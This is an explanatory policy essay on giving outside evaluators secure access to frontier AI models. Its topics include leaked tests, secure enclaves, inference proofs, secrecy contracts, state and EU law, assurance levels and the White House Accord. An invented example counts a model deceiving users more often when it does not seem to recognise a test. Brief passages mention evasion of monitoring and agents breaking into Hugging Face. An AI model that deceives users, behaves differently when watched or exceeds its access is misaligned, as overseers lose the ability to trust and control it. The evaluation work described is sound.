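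Suppose a model responds safely to 80 percent of the dangerous prompts it has never seen, and to every prompt it has trained on. If a share $m$ of a test has leaked into its training, the model scores

$$0.8(1-m) + m = 0.8 + 0.2m$$

With half of the test leaked, the score is 90 percent, and the model seems to fail half as often as it really does.

This can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of leaked benchmarks in about half of 31 models. Those benchmarks were public, so the result is weak evidence about private tests. Evaluators have mostly protected private tests with contracts and "zero-logging" rules, under which the developer agrees not to store the prompts. Writing for Google DeepMind, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that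 these methods have long kept outside prompts confidential. That may be true, but evaluators have no good way to check.

Some tests, such as a government's questions about biological weapons, would be dangerous to reveal even if nobody trained on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most proposals for secure access don't protect the evaluator's privacy, because they let the developer see or approve the audit code.

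### Controlled interfaces

The simplest safeguard is an interface on the developer's own servers. An evaluator can request outputs such as token probabilities, or a version of the model fine-tuned on certain examples. The servers return the results without the weights ever leaving them. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything the evaluator does. The developer can reuse the interface for other evaluators.

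The results can still leak information about the model's design. A model computes its scores for all possible tokens by multiplying a list of internal numbers by a fixed table. Someone who collects enough full sets of scores can work out how long that list is. The developer can return rounded scores or only the highest few, but then the evaluator's measurements are less precise.

An interface can also cover training data. EleutherAI, a research group, and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, demonstrated a way for outsiders to query an unpublished training set. An evaluator could use something like this to ask how many documents discuss a certain pathogen. A long series of narrow questions might reveal individual documents, however. One remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer. For a simple count, a standard version adds noise with a typical size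 of

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the count will be off by about 14. That hardly matters if the true count is 5,000, but it hides whether any single document is in the set. If the server draws fresh noise each time, an evaluator who asks the same question 100 times and averages the answers can cut the error to 1.4, so the server also has to limit the number of questions.

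Interfaces do little to protect the evaluator's secrets, because the developer can read every prompt. The evaluator also has to trust that the server is running the intended model.

### Working on the developer's premises

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site work to any remote access. On site, the developer keeps control of its weights and data, and the evaluator can look at almost anything. They thought on-site work was not yet feasible, mainly because governments might treat foreign inspectors as spies and AI has no international body like the nuclear inspectorate. Anthropic and OpenAI have since avoided these problems by inviting evaluators on site under private agreements.

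The usual precautions come from other industries. Visitors pass a background check, read documents in a special room, and get access only to what their task requires. They may also have to work on company machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic. These measures make it much harder to copy files, but they can't stop people from remembering what they read. Working on company machines also exposes the evaluator's tests to the company, which can usually inspect its own computers.

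On-site work probably takes more of the developer's staff time than any other arrangement. It is also the best for exploring, because an evaluator who notices something odd can look at the transcript, question the engineer and run another experiment the same afternoon.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that computes on data its operator cannot read. It can protect both the evaluator's prompts and the developer's weights, since the two are combined only inside the enclave.

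The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in memory with it, so someone who opened the machine and copied its memory would get only scrambled data.

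Encryption is no help if the software inside the enclave sends the data to somebody. The chip therefore computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The chip then signs a report:

$$R = \text{Sign}_k\big(H(\text{software}),\ n,\ K\big)$$

Here $k$ is the chip's private key and $H$ is the hash. The person asking for the report chooses the random number $n$, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. $K$ is a public key created for this session, which the participants use to encrypt whatever they send. If the source code is public, each participant can rebuild the software, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the report, so they know which program will handle their data before they send any.

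Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, would remove the need to trust a chip maker. But Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from ready for modern language models.

### Trials of enclaves

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial across two organisations. OpenMined ran it with Anthropic and what was then the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own. The institute supplied five rows of a public set of biology questions. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

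*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a prototype in which Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions. The institute's side could see the model's architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real case. Both the model and the questions were public, so neither organisation had to risk anything. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes another prototype, which ran standard safety benchmarks on Meta's open Llama-3.1 model.

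In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, inside an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before, taken from the reserve set of a safety benchmark called AILuminate and covering subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

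The trial protected the evaluators less than the term "double-blind" suggests. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the user, but in this trial Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services signed and verified the enclave's reports, and that outsiders could not fully reproduce one layer of the software or inspect some of Google's proprietary code inside the enclave. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. The evaluators still had more protection than a promise not to keep their prompts, but they had to trust that Google had not left itself a way to read them.

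Trask and colleagues published no safety scores for the model, so the trial is evidence that the procedure works, but not that it finds anything new. They put the overhead at under 5 percent of computing power, a figure that comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chips, and was not measured in the trial. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

Model size is a harder problem. The trial used a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would need at least 25 such chips just to hold it. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and an observer might learn something about the model from the timing of those exchanges. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current enclaves are generally unsuitable for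 the largest frontier models and offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

### A secret test and a probe, from start to finish

Most steps in this invented example follow the procedure in *Double Blind Evals*. An evaluator has 500 secret prompts designed to get a model to deceive its user. The evaluator wants to know how often the model does so, and whether it does so less often when its activations suggest that it has recognised a test. The evaluator will never see the weights and has agreed to receive only scores.

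1. The developer supplies a mock model, which accepts the same commands as the real one but has meaningless weights. The evaluator uses it to write and debug its code.
2. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. Both sides check the signed report against the software they expect.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in the 500 prompts, more prompts for building the probe, and a program that will grade the model's answers.
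4. Each side reviews the other's code. If one side has blacked out part of its code, a tool confirms that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Both sides approve the run. The software feeds the probe's training prompts through the model and works out which direction in its activations marks a test. The evaluator can't bring a finished probe, because that direction differs from model to model.
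6. The software runs the 500 secret prompts, records the probe's verdict on each and grades each answer.
7. The evaluator receives four counts. The enclave shuts down, and the temporary key disappears with it.

| | Model deceived the user | Model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the prompt as a test | 1 | 399 |
| Probe reads the prompt as real | 9 | 91 |

Someone who saw only the answers would report that the model deceived users 2 percent of the time. The evaluator can report that the rate was 0.25 percent when the model seemed to recognise a test and 9 percent when it did not. This difference is a good reason to distrust the 2 percent figure, though the two groups of prompts might also differ in some other way.

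These counts reveal almost nothing about the weights. Four numbers between 0 and 500 carry at most 36 bits of information, while the weights of the trillion-weight model take up 16 trillion bits. But 36 bits can easily encode one fact about the design, such as the number of layers, so the developer still has to check how the code produces the counts. Raw activations would reveal much more. If one layer produces 10,000 16-bit numbers per token, that is 160,000 bits for each token.

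Both sides have to trust that the chip makers have kept their keys secret and that nobody with physical access to the machine will attack it. The developer can't see the prompts behind the scores, so it also has to trust the evaluator to describe them fairly. The evaluator has to trust any developer code it could not inspect. It also needs some assurance that the developer loaded the model it actually uses and not a better-behaved one.

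Because the evaluator receives only scores, it can't read the nine deceptive answers to find out whether they were serious or whether the grading program misjudged them. The developer can't read them either, and it will probably ask for the prompts so that it can fix the problem. But the evaluator can't use a prompt as a secret test after sharing it. It could share 250 of the 500 prompts, chosen at random, and keep the rest to check whether the repair works on prompts the developer has never seen.

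### Proving which model produced an answer

Companies that sell access to a model can change what customers get without telling them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists several changes that save money, including using a smaller model, rounding the weights more coarsely, allowing less reasoning, and reusing an old answer to a similar question. If a company does this only occasionally, customers can't detect it from the text. Evaluators can't either, and a developer that wanted a good evaluation result would have a stronger motive to make such changes than a company trying to save money.

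A cryptographic proof could settle the matter. The developer first publishes a commitment $C_W$, a kind of sealed fingerprint that fixes the weights $W$ without revealing them. For each answer $y$, it then supplies a proof that

$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

where $F$ is the model's calculation, $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the random seed for picking tokens. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns that the equation holds and nothing more about the weights. *Sable* (2026) notes that anyone can check such a proof, at any later time, without having to trust special hardware.

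These proofs are still slow. According to *Sable*, earlier systems handled language models with up to 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes per run. If each of the 500 answers in the example were one run, proving them all could take about five days, even for a model much smaller than the leading ones. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights, and proposes a lighter method. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) cites an estimate that one system is thousands of times slower than running the model.

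Rounding further complicates proofs, because a proof has to refer to an exact calculation. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server changes the order depending on how many requests it is handling. Occasionally this changes which token the model produces, and then everything after it changes too.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it looked at offered proofs of this kind as a product. But research groups have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and the speakers at FAR.AI's workshop thought it increasingly plausible that real-time proofs for frontier models would be possible within a few years.

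Recomputation takes less computing power to check that answers came from the model the developer named. Someone who holds the weights reruns a sample of the prompts and compares the answers. If the developer used a different model for 1 percent of its answers, rechecking 300 at random would catch at least one of the substituted answers about 95 percent of the time.

The rounding problem also affects recomputation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software from the company Thinking Machines Lab that gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of a small model but reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent. A newer approach enforces exact repetition only for the traffic that needs it. Another option is to fingerprint a model's activations. MATS, a research training programme, lists a method that could detect almost perfectly, from two output tokens, whether somebody had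 rounded the weights to four bits each.

Recomputation requires a trustworthy person or machine with access to the weights. If only the developer has access, outsiders still have to take its word. An enclave could do the recomputation if the model fits inside it.

Anthropic has made the most public progress towards using such checks on a frontier model. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, it has built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began to sign all the tokens that pass through its internal systems, which has already exposed one very rare, harmless fault. Anthropic renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to get high assurance. It has not published how much overhead the check adds,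 and it does not appear to have given outsiders a way to run it themselves.

Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation, so if a model gives false medical advice, the proof confirms only that this model gave it. The proof may also not cover the software around the model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable, which disclosed that Anthropic would silently make the model's behaviour worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. Anthropic later reversed this policy. The weights would have been the same with or without this intervention, so an evaluator needs a commitment to the whole system, including its filters and standing instructions.

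### Secrecy agreements and METR's rules

Contracts can address risks that technical safeguards can't, mainly that people will disclose what they know. Tlaie and Farrell list non-disclosure clauses with clear penalties and time limits, training in how to handle sensitive material, and standard terms for what an assessment includes. Standard terms also shorten negotiations. But a penalty works only if someone can prove a leak, which is difficult when the leak is a half-remembered idea, and few evaluators could afford to compensate a developer for a stolen model.

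Secrecy agreements can also silence people who ought to speak. Tlaie and Farrell warn that these agreements should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. An agreement could allow an evaluator to report crimes or immediate dangers to the authorities while forbidding it to publish trade secrets.

The evaluator's internal practices matter as much as the contract. METR labels its documents and message channels with one of six confidentiality levels, so staff don't have to remember how sensitive each one is. Researchers evaluating an unreleased model use animal codenames and work in a secret copy of METR's testing code, and the computer system stops colleagues from reading the transcripts. This separation limits the damage if an attacker breaks in or an employee is untrustworthy.

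METR also logs slips and near-misses, reviews what went wrong each time, and praises people who handle secrets carefully. Only approved devices can log in to most of its services. METR tests its security at least once a year and gets regular advice from outside experts. It holds a Type I certificate for SOC 2, a common standard for companies that handle other people's data. A Type I certificate covers how an organisation has designed its controls at one date, not how well they work over time.

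METR's staff may comment on a developer using only public information. For example, they can point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. But if a company publicly claims to monitor all its AI agents, and a METR researcher has learned on the inside that it doesn't, the researcher can't correct the claim in an interview or a post. METR could raise the matter in a published assessment, which does draw on non-public information, but the developer often has the right to redact it. The rules protect developers' secrets well, but they also steer criticism into these assessments, where developers have the most control over it.

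### Which costs safeguards can lower

Safeguards can greatly reduce the risk that an evaluation leads to stolen weights or leaked tests, and some developers have their own reasons to install them. To protect its weights and its users' data, Anthropic worked with the security company Pattern Labs on "confidential inference", which keeps data encrypted except on servers verified as trustworthy. A developer that has already paid for such a system can give evaluators access through it more cheaply.

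Training methods are harder to protect because a person usually has to understand them to judge them. METR could not have conducted its interviews at Anthropic inside an enclave. FAR.AI's workshop raised the possibility of having an AI model analyse confidential material and release only a summary. The model might process a year of training logs inside an enclave, answer one agreed question and retain nothing else. The developer and the evaluator would both have to trust the model, and the evaluator would need a new agreement to ask a follow-up question.

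Safeguards can also add to the developer's work. In the earlier invented example, access was worth 3 to the developer and cost it 5, of which a 1 percent chance of a leak made up 3. Suppose an enclave cuts that chance to 0.1 percent but adds 0.5 in code review. The cost becomes

$$0.3 + 1.5 + 1 = 2.8$$

and the developer agrees. But that example left out damaging findings. If the developer expects these to cost it even 0.5 on average, the total rises to 3.3 and it refuses again.

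An enclave may even make a damaging finding worse for the developer. Both good and bad scores on a secret test are more convincing because the developer could not have trained on the questions. The developer also can't check the prompts for mistakes that would explain a bad score. It can limit its exposure by agreeing in advance to release only a few scores, but this would also prevent the evaluator from reporting a danger that neither side had thought to measure.

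## What outside pressure could make granting access worthwhile?

Better safeguards reduce some of the downsides of access for a developer, but not the harm from a damaging finding. If a developer would still rather refuse, outsiders can change its mind by rewarding access or penalizing refusal. Governments, customers, insurers, investors and job applicants can all do some of this. So far, most of them ask for no more than a report, which a developer can usually produce without giving anyone access to its training records or the inside of its models.

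### Europe's law and code

The European Union has the strongest power to penalise refusal. Its AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand information or access to models, or order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be \$1.5 billion for a company with \$50 billion in revenue. The Commission does not appear to have announced any use of this power against a frontier developer, and the Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally.

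Independent evaluators have to rely on the voluntary Code of Practice and its promise of "appropriate" access. Under the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), "appropriate" measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The appendices on evaluators, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), list activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the versions of a model with the fewest safety measures among their examples of adequate access.

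That list comes closer to a duty to open model internals than anything in the American state laws. But activations and gradients are only examples, so a company can argue that a particular test does not need them. The state of the art also depends on what developers have already done. Charnock and colleagues had to define it from the access that companies had already offered, which did not include full activations. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may raise the standard. A developer that grants deeper access makes it harder for itself and its rivals to refuse later, so all of them have a reason to withhold it.

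The Code lets a signatory skip external evaluation if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the company cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Since qualified evaluators are scarce, a company that searched late and offered poor terms might well find none. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

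### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Developers also have to describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed for mandatory audits in both states and lost.

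A developer could satisfy these two laws by reporting that no outsider took part. That requirement has a little value, because a developer that might otherwise have stayed silent must admit this publicly, and customers and journalists can use the admission. The laws attach no other consequence to refusing access.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The auditor's pay cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have any other financial interest in the other (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The developer then has 30 days to publish a "high-level summary" (quoted in Crowell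 & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards (DLA Piper, 2026).

Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. How deep such an audit goes will depend on how people interpret "reasonably necessary", but the auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. If the developer promised in its framework to examine activations for signs that a model recognises tests, the auditor can ask for the results and perhaps for a repeat of the analysis. If the developer promised only to "assess" dangerous capabilities, proof that somebody ran an assessment may be enough. Illinois does dictate some subjects,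 including risks from the internal use of models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The developer still decides how specific its promises are, and more specific promises will bring more thorough audits.

None of the three state laws appears to require a developer to show anyone its weights, activations or gradients. Enforcement is also fairly light. In each state, only the attorney general can seek penalties. New York caps these at \$1 million for a first violation, a trivial sum for a leading developer.

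### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can satisfy the same law but differ greatly in how much they would catch. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors could state how far readers should trust their conclusions. AALs grade how sure evaluators can be after an audit, while the access levels of Charnock and colleagues cover what evaluators receive.

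| Level | Typical access | A conclusion it could support | What it could still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of black-box testing, with chain of thought and logits | Standard tests found no sign of a given dangerous ability in one system | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | Already |
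| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box testing, plus internal safety arguments, computing records and interviews | The company ran its own tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of white-box access, with authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
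| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access by several teams, with surprise inspections and hardware checks | The company kept to its limits even if it was trying to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also said that when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors do. This would penalise refusal within the audit, without any new law.

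The levels are meant to prevent "abstraction errors", in which readers take a correct finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole company. An auditor might confirm that a company's main chatbot has good filters, even though an internal model with broader permissions has none. A developer that wants a clean report with little effort can exploit this by offering for inspection the product most likely to pass.

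METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in length, use of internal records and interviews. But METR studied only one question and could not test the unreleased models. No outside evaluator is known to have AAL-3 access, which includes the right to examine any system or decision.

Brundage and colleagues made eight recommendations. Progress since then has been fastest on the two about research, which called for more work on auditing methods and for trials of the highest levels. Google's enclave trial and Anthropic's inference verification are both steps towards AAL-3, though neither gives outsiders anything close to that level. Brundage and colleagues also recommended accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, with powers like those of the American board that inspects financial auditors. So far, evaluators have their own voluntary standard, AEF-1,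 and two members of Congress have circulated a draft bill, the "Great American AI Act". According to DLA Piper, the draft would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers.

Another recommendation was for philanthropists, insurers and others to pay for independent checks on audit quality, but no such programme appears to exist on any scale. The remaining three concern insurance, government purchasing and legal protection for researchers, and no government appears to have adopted them as proposed. But Illinois has made audits compulsory, which is a stronger incentive than any of the eight recommendations.

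### Buyers, insurers, investors and recruits

A government can refuse to buy a model until an auditor has examined its developer. Brundage and colleagues want the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. Consider an invented contract that earns a developer \$60 million in profit and requires an audit costing \$1 million. If the audit carries a 1 percent chance of a leak, the developer should accept as long as a leak would cost it less than

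$$\frac{\$60\text{ million} - \$1\text{ million}}{0.01} = \$5.9\text{ billion}$$

A limited audit of one product could hardly cause a loss that large, but an inspection of training methods might do so at a company worth more than \$1 trillion. Purchasing rules could therefore easily secure AAL-1 and probably AAL-2, but few single contracts are big enough to persuade a leading developer to give access to its most valuable secrets. The developer could also limit the audit to the version it sells to the government, and an agency that already depends on a model will find it hard to stop using it.

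Insurers can reward access with cheaper cover, but many are still deciding whether to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require explicit AI cover from any developer that sells to government. A developer that needed cover to win contracts could not go without it. For now, a large developer can bear its own losses, or buy a policy against ordinary failures that requires little inspection. Insurers could also settle for an assessment that stops well short of deep access. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and the American accountants' institute recently announced one that combines a security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Such frequent testing helps businesses that deploy agents, but it doesn't require anyone to see how a developer trained the model.

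Investors have more direct influence than insurers but have shown less interest in using it to press for outside access. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above \$2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law penalises a company for misleading investors, and a frank warning does much to satisfy that law without anyone having to verify how large the risk is.

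The threat of liability and an outside assessment may work well together. Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research five days after METR published evidence about it. The timing doesn't prove that METR's report caused the statement, but a company preparing to sell shares would find it hard to contradict an assessor who had seen its records. OpenAI postponed its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Sam Altman's words. It was reportedly seeking at least \$30 billion from private investors at the time. Investors providing that much could require an audit as a condition of investing, but none appears to have said publicly that it did.

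Amodei thinks the job market is an underrated pressure. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He is a founder describing his own strategy, so his account deserves some discounting. But researchers are scarce, and Altman did match Amodei's pledge to host evaluators the same day. Still, recruits mostly see announcements, so a developer can attract them with one and then negotiate narrow terms for access.

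### People who look without permission

Legal protection for good-faith researchers makes a company's refusal to grant access less effective, though it neither rewards access nor penalises refusal. A researcher who probes a public model for dangerous behaviour may break the company's terms of use, and risks losing the account or being sued. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", legal protections for researchers and auditors who follow recognised good practice. Anyone who did not follow it would be excluded, so that nobody could use research as an excuse for causing harm.

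Such protection would mainly help people with black-box access. It would stop a company from punishing a researcher who finds a fault through the public product, but the company could comply fully without giving any outsider access to the model's internals, such as its activations.

Employees already have access, and some laws protect them if they speak up. California lets certain employees sue over retaliation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois goes further. Large developers there must run an anonymous reporting process, give the reporting employee monthly updates, and summarise disclosures for directors every quarter. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Embedded evaluators are there to look for problems and see much of what employees see, but these protections may not cover them, because someone on METR's payroll probably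 does not count as an employee of Anthropic.

### What gives a bank examiner power

Amodei compared Anthropic's embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In the United States, federal examiners work year-round at the largest banks, where they have desks and daily access to staff. METR's team at Anthropic has a similar working arrangement but very different powers.

| | Federal bank examiner | METR's team at Anthropic |
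|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Comes from law, and the bank cannot withdraw it | Comes from Anthropic's promise |
| Power to get answers | Can examine all of the bank's affairs and question officers under oath, and obstruction is a crime | None in law |
| Power to force changes | The agency can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice, and remove executives | Can criticise |
| Income | Mostly compulsory fees or the central bank's own income | Mostly donations |
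| Legal advice shown to them | Stays protected from other parties | May lose its protection |
| Publication | Examination reports are confidential | Publishes reports, with Anthropic's redactions |

The law lets a bank show an examiner its lawyers' advice without making that advice available to everyone who might sue. An AI developer has no such assurance when it shares documents with a private evaluator, so its lawyers have good reason to withhold the most candid ones. Legislators could extend the protection to these documents without giving evaluators any power over the company. Federal law also bars senior examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave their agency. No such law covers the METR team member who discussed a job with Anthropic during the acceleration assessment.

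Bank examiners can work in secret because they have ways to act other than publishing. An outside evaluator's influence depends almost entirely on its readers, so redactions weaken METR much more than confidentiality weakens a bank supervisor. Transluce's right to take unredacted findings to OpenAI's oversight committee partly makes up for redactions, but that committee is not a public authority.

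Legal power does not guarantee that anyone will use it well. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. Bank examiners can enforce agreed standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold. There is no comparable standard for how well a developer controls its models, so an AI examiner with every power in the table would still have to argue about what counts as a violation.

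### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of oversight. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to check again, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

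The Accord at least extends the principle to Meta and xAI, which had announced no embedded evaluators of their own. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that broke it would lose some goodwill at the White House and suffer some embarrassment. If the company had advertised an outside audit and never held one, it might also face a claim that it had deceived its customers.

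Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's company sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the Accord does leave this gap. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, ask the firm to confirm that the monitoring software was running, and tell the public it had honoured the Accord.

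The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so the companies being audited may end up writing the criteria. The Accord leaves open turning these measures into law. Amodei called the Accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump.

### Amodei's outline for a law

Before the Accord, Anthropic had asked for compulsory outside evaluation. Its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder, the plan also includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, which would stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators.

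By November, Amodei wanted evaluators inside the companies. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable, under a defined procedure.
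3. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.
5. Rules moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The third principle would remove the main weakness of the present arrangements, because a developer could no longer end the access after a harsh report. Amodei argues that the requirement must apply to every company, since a single one that defects can put the public at risk. In the two-developer game, such a law would supply the penalty that makes promises believable. Much would depend on the law's wording, because "safety practices and risk controls" could be read to exclude a model's activations and training methods, and a reluctant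 developer would argue for that reading.

A law is also some way off. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, and that Democrats were unlikely to win enough Republican votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful about Republican support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's appeal was poorly received outside Anthropic. The administration has accepted some oversight, though. In June, Trump issued an order on reviewing frontier models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed (Fortune, 2026).

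### Objections to compulsory access

An audit can turn into box-ticking, where the auditor confirms that the right documents exist but learns little about how dangerous the system is. Illinois's focus on compliance makes this a serious risk. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and investigate whatever looks wrong, and would have conclusions expire when the system changes. Companies would find such audits harder to game, but comparing results between companies would also be more difficult.

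Checklist audits can still be useful. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an auditor with a checklist might have asked whether OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring was running. But a checklist helps only if someone thought to include the right question, so it cannot replace an evaluator with time to explore.

A shortage of auditors could make compulsory access slow or shallow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the proposal, the center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Such a rule would restrain developers only as far as the center had enough staff to meet its deadlines, so a developer could benefit from keeping it busy.

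The small number of frontier developers makes the shortage less daunting than it looks. METR's acceleration assessment took about 28 weeks of one person's work. Four studies of that size a year at each of six companies would take

$$28 \times 4 \times 6 = 672 \text{ person-weeks}$$

or about 15 people working 45 weeks a year. Governments and donors could pay for that many, though finding them would be harder, and AAL-3 would need far more. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with roughly five frontier companies, a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. MultiState notes that Illinois's delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to prepare.

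Smaller companies worry about the expense. If continuous auditing costs \$5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns \$500 million and 0.05 percent for one that earns \$10 billion. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market. New York's main duties start at \$500 million in revenue, which spares start-ups but also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model. Scaling the depth of the audit to the model's capability would fit the risk better, as Brundage and colleagues suggest by asking more of the most advanced developers.

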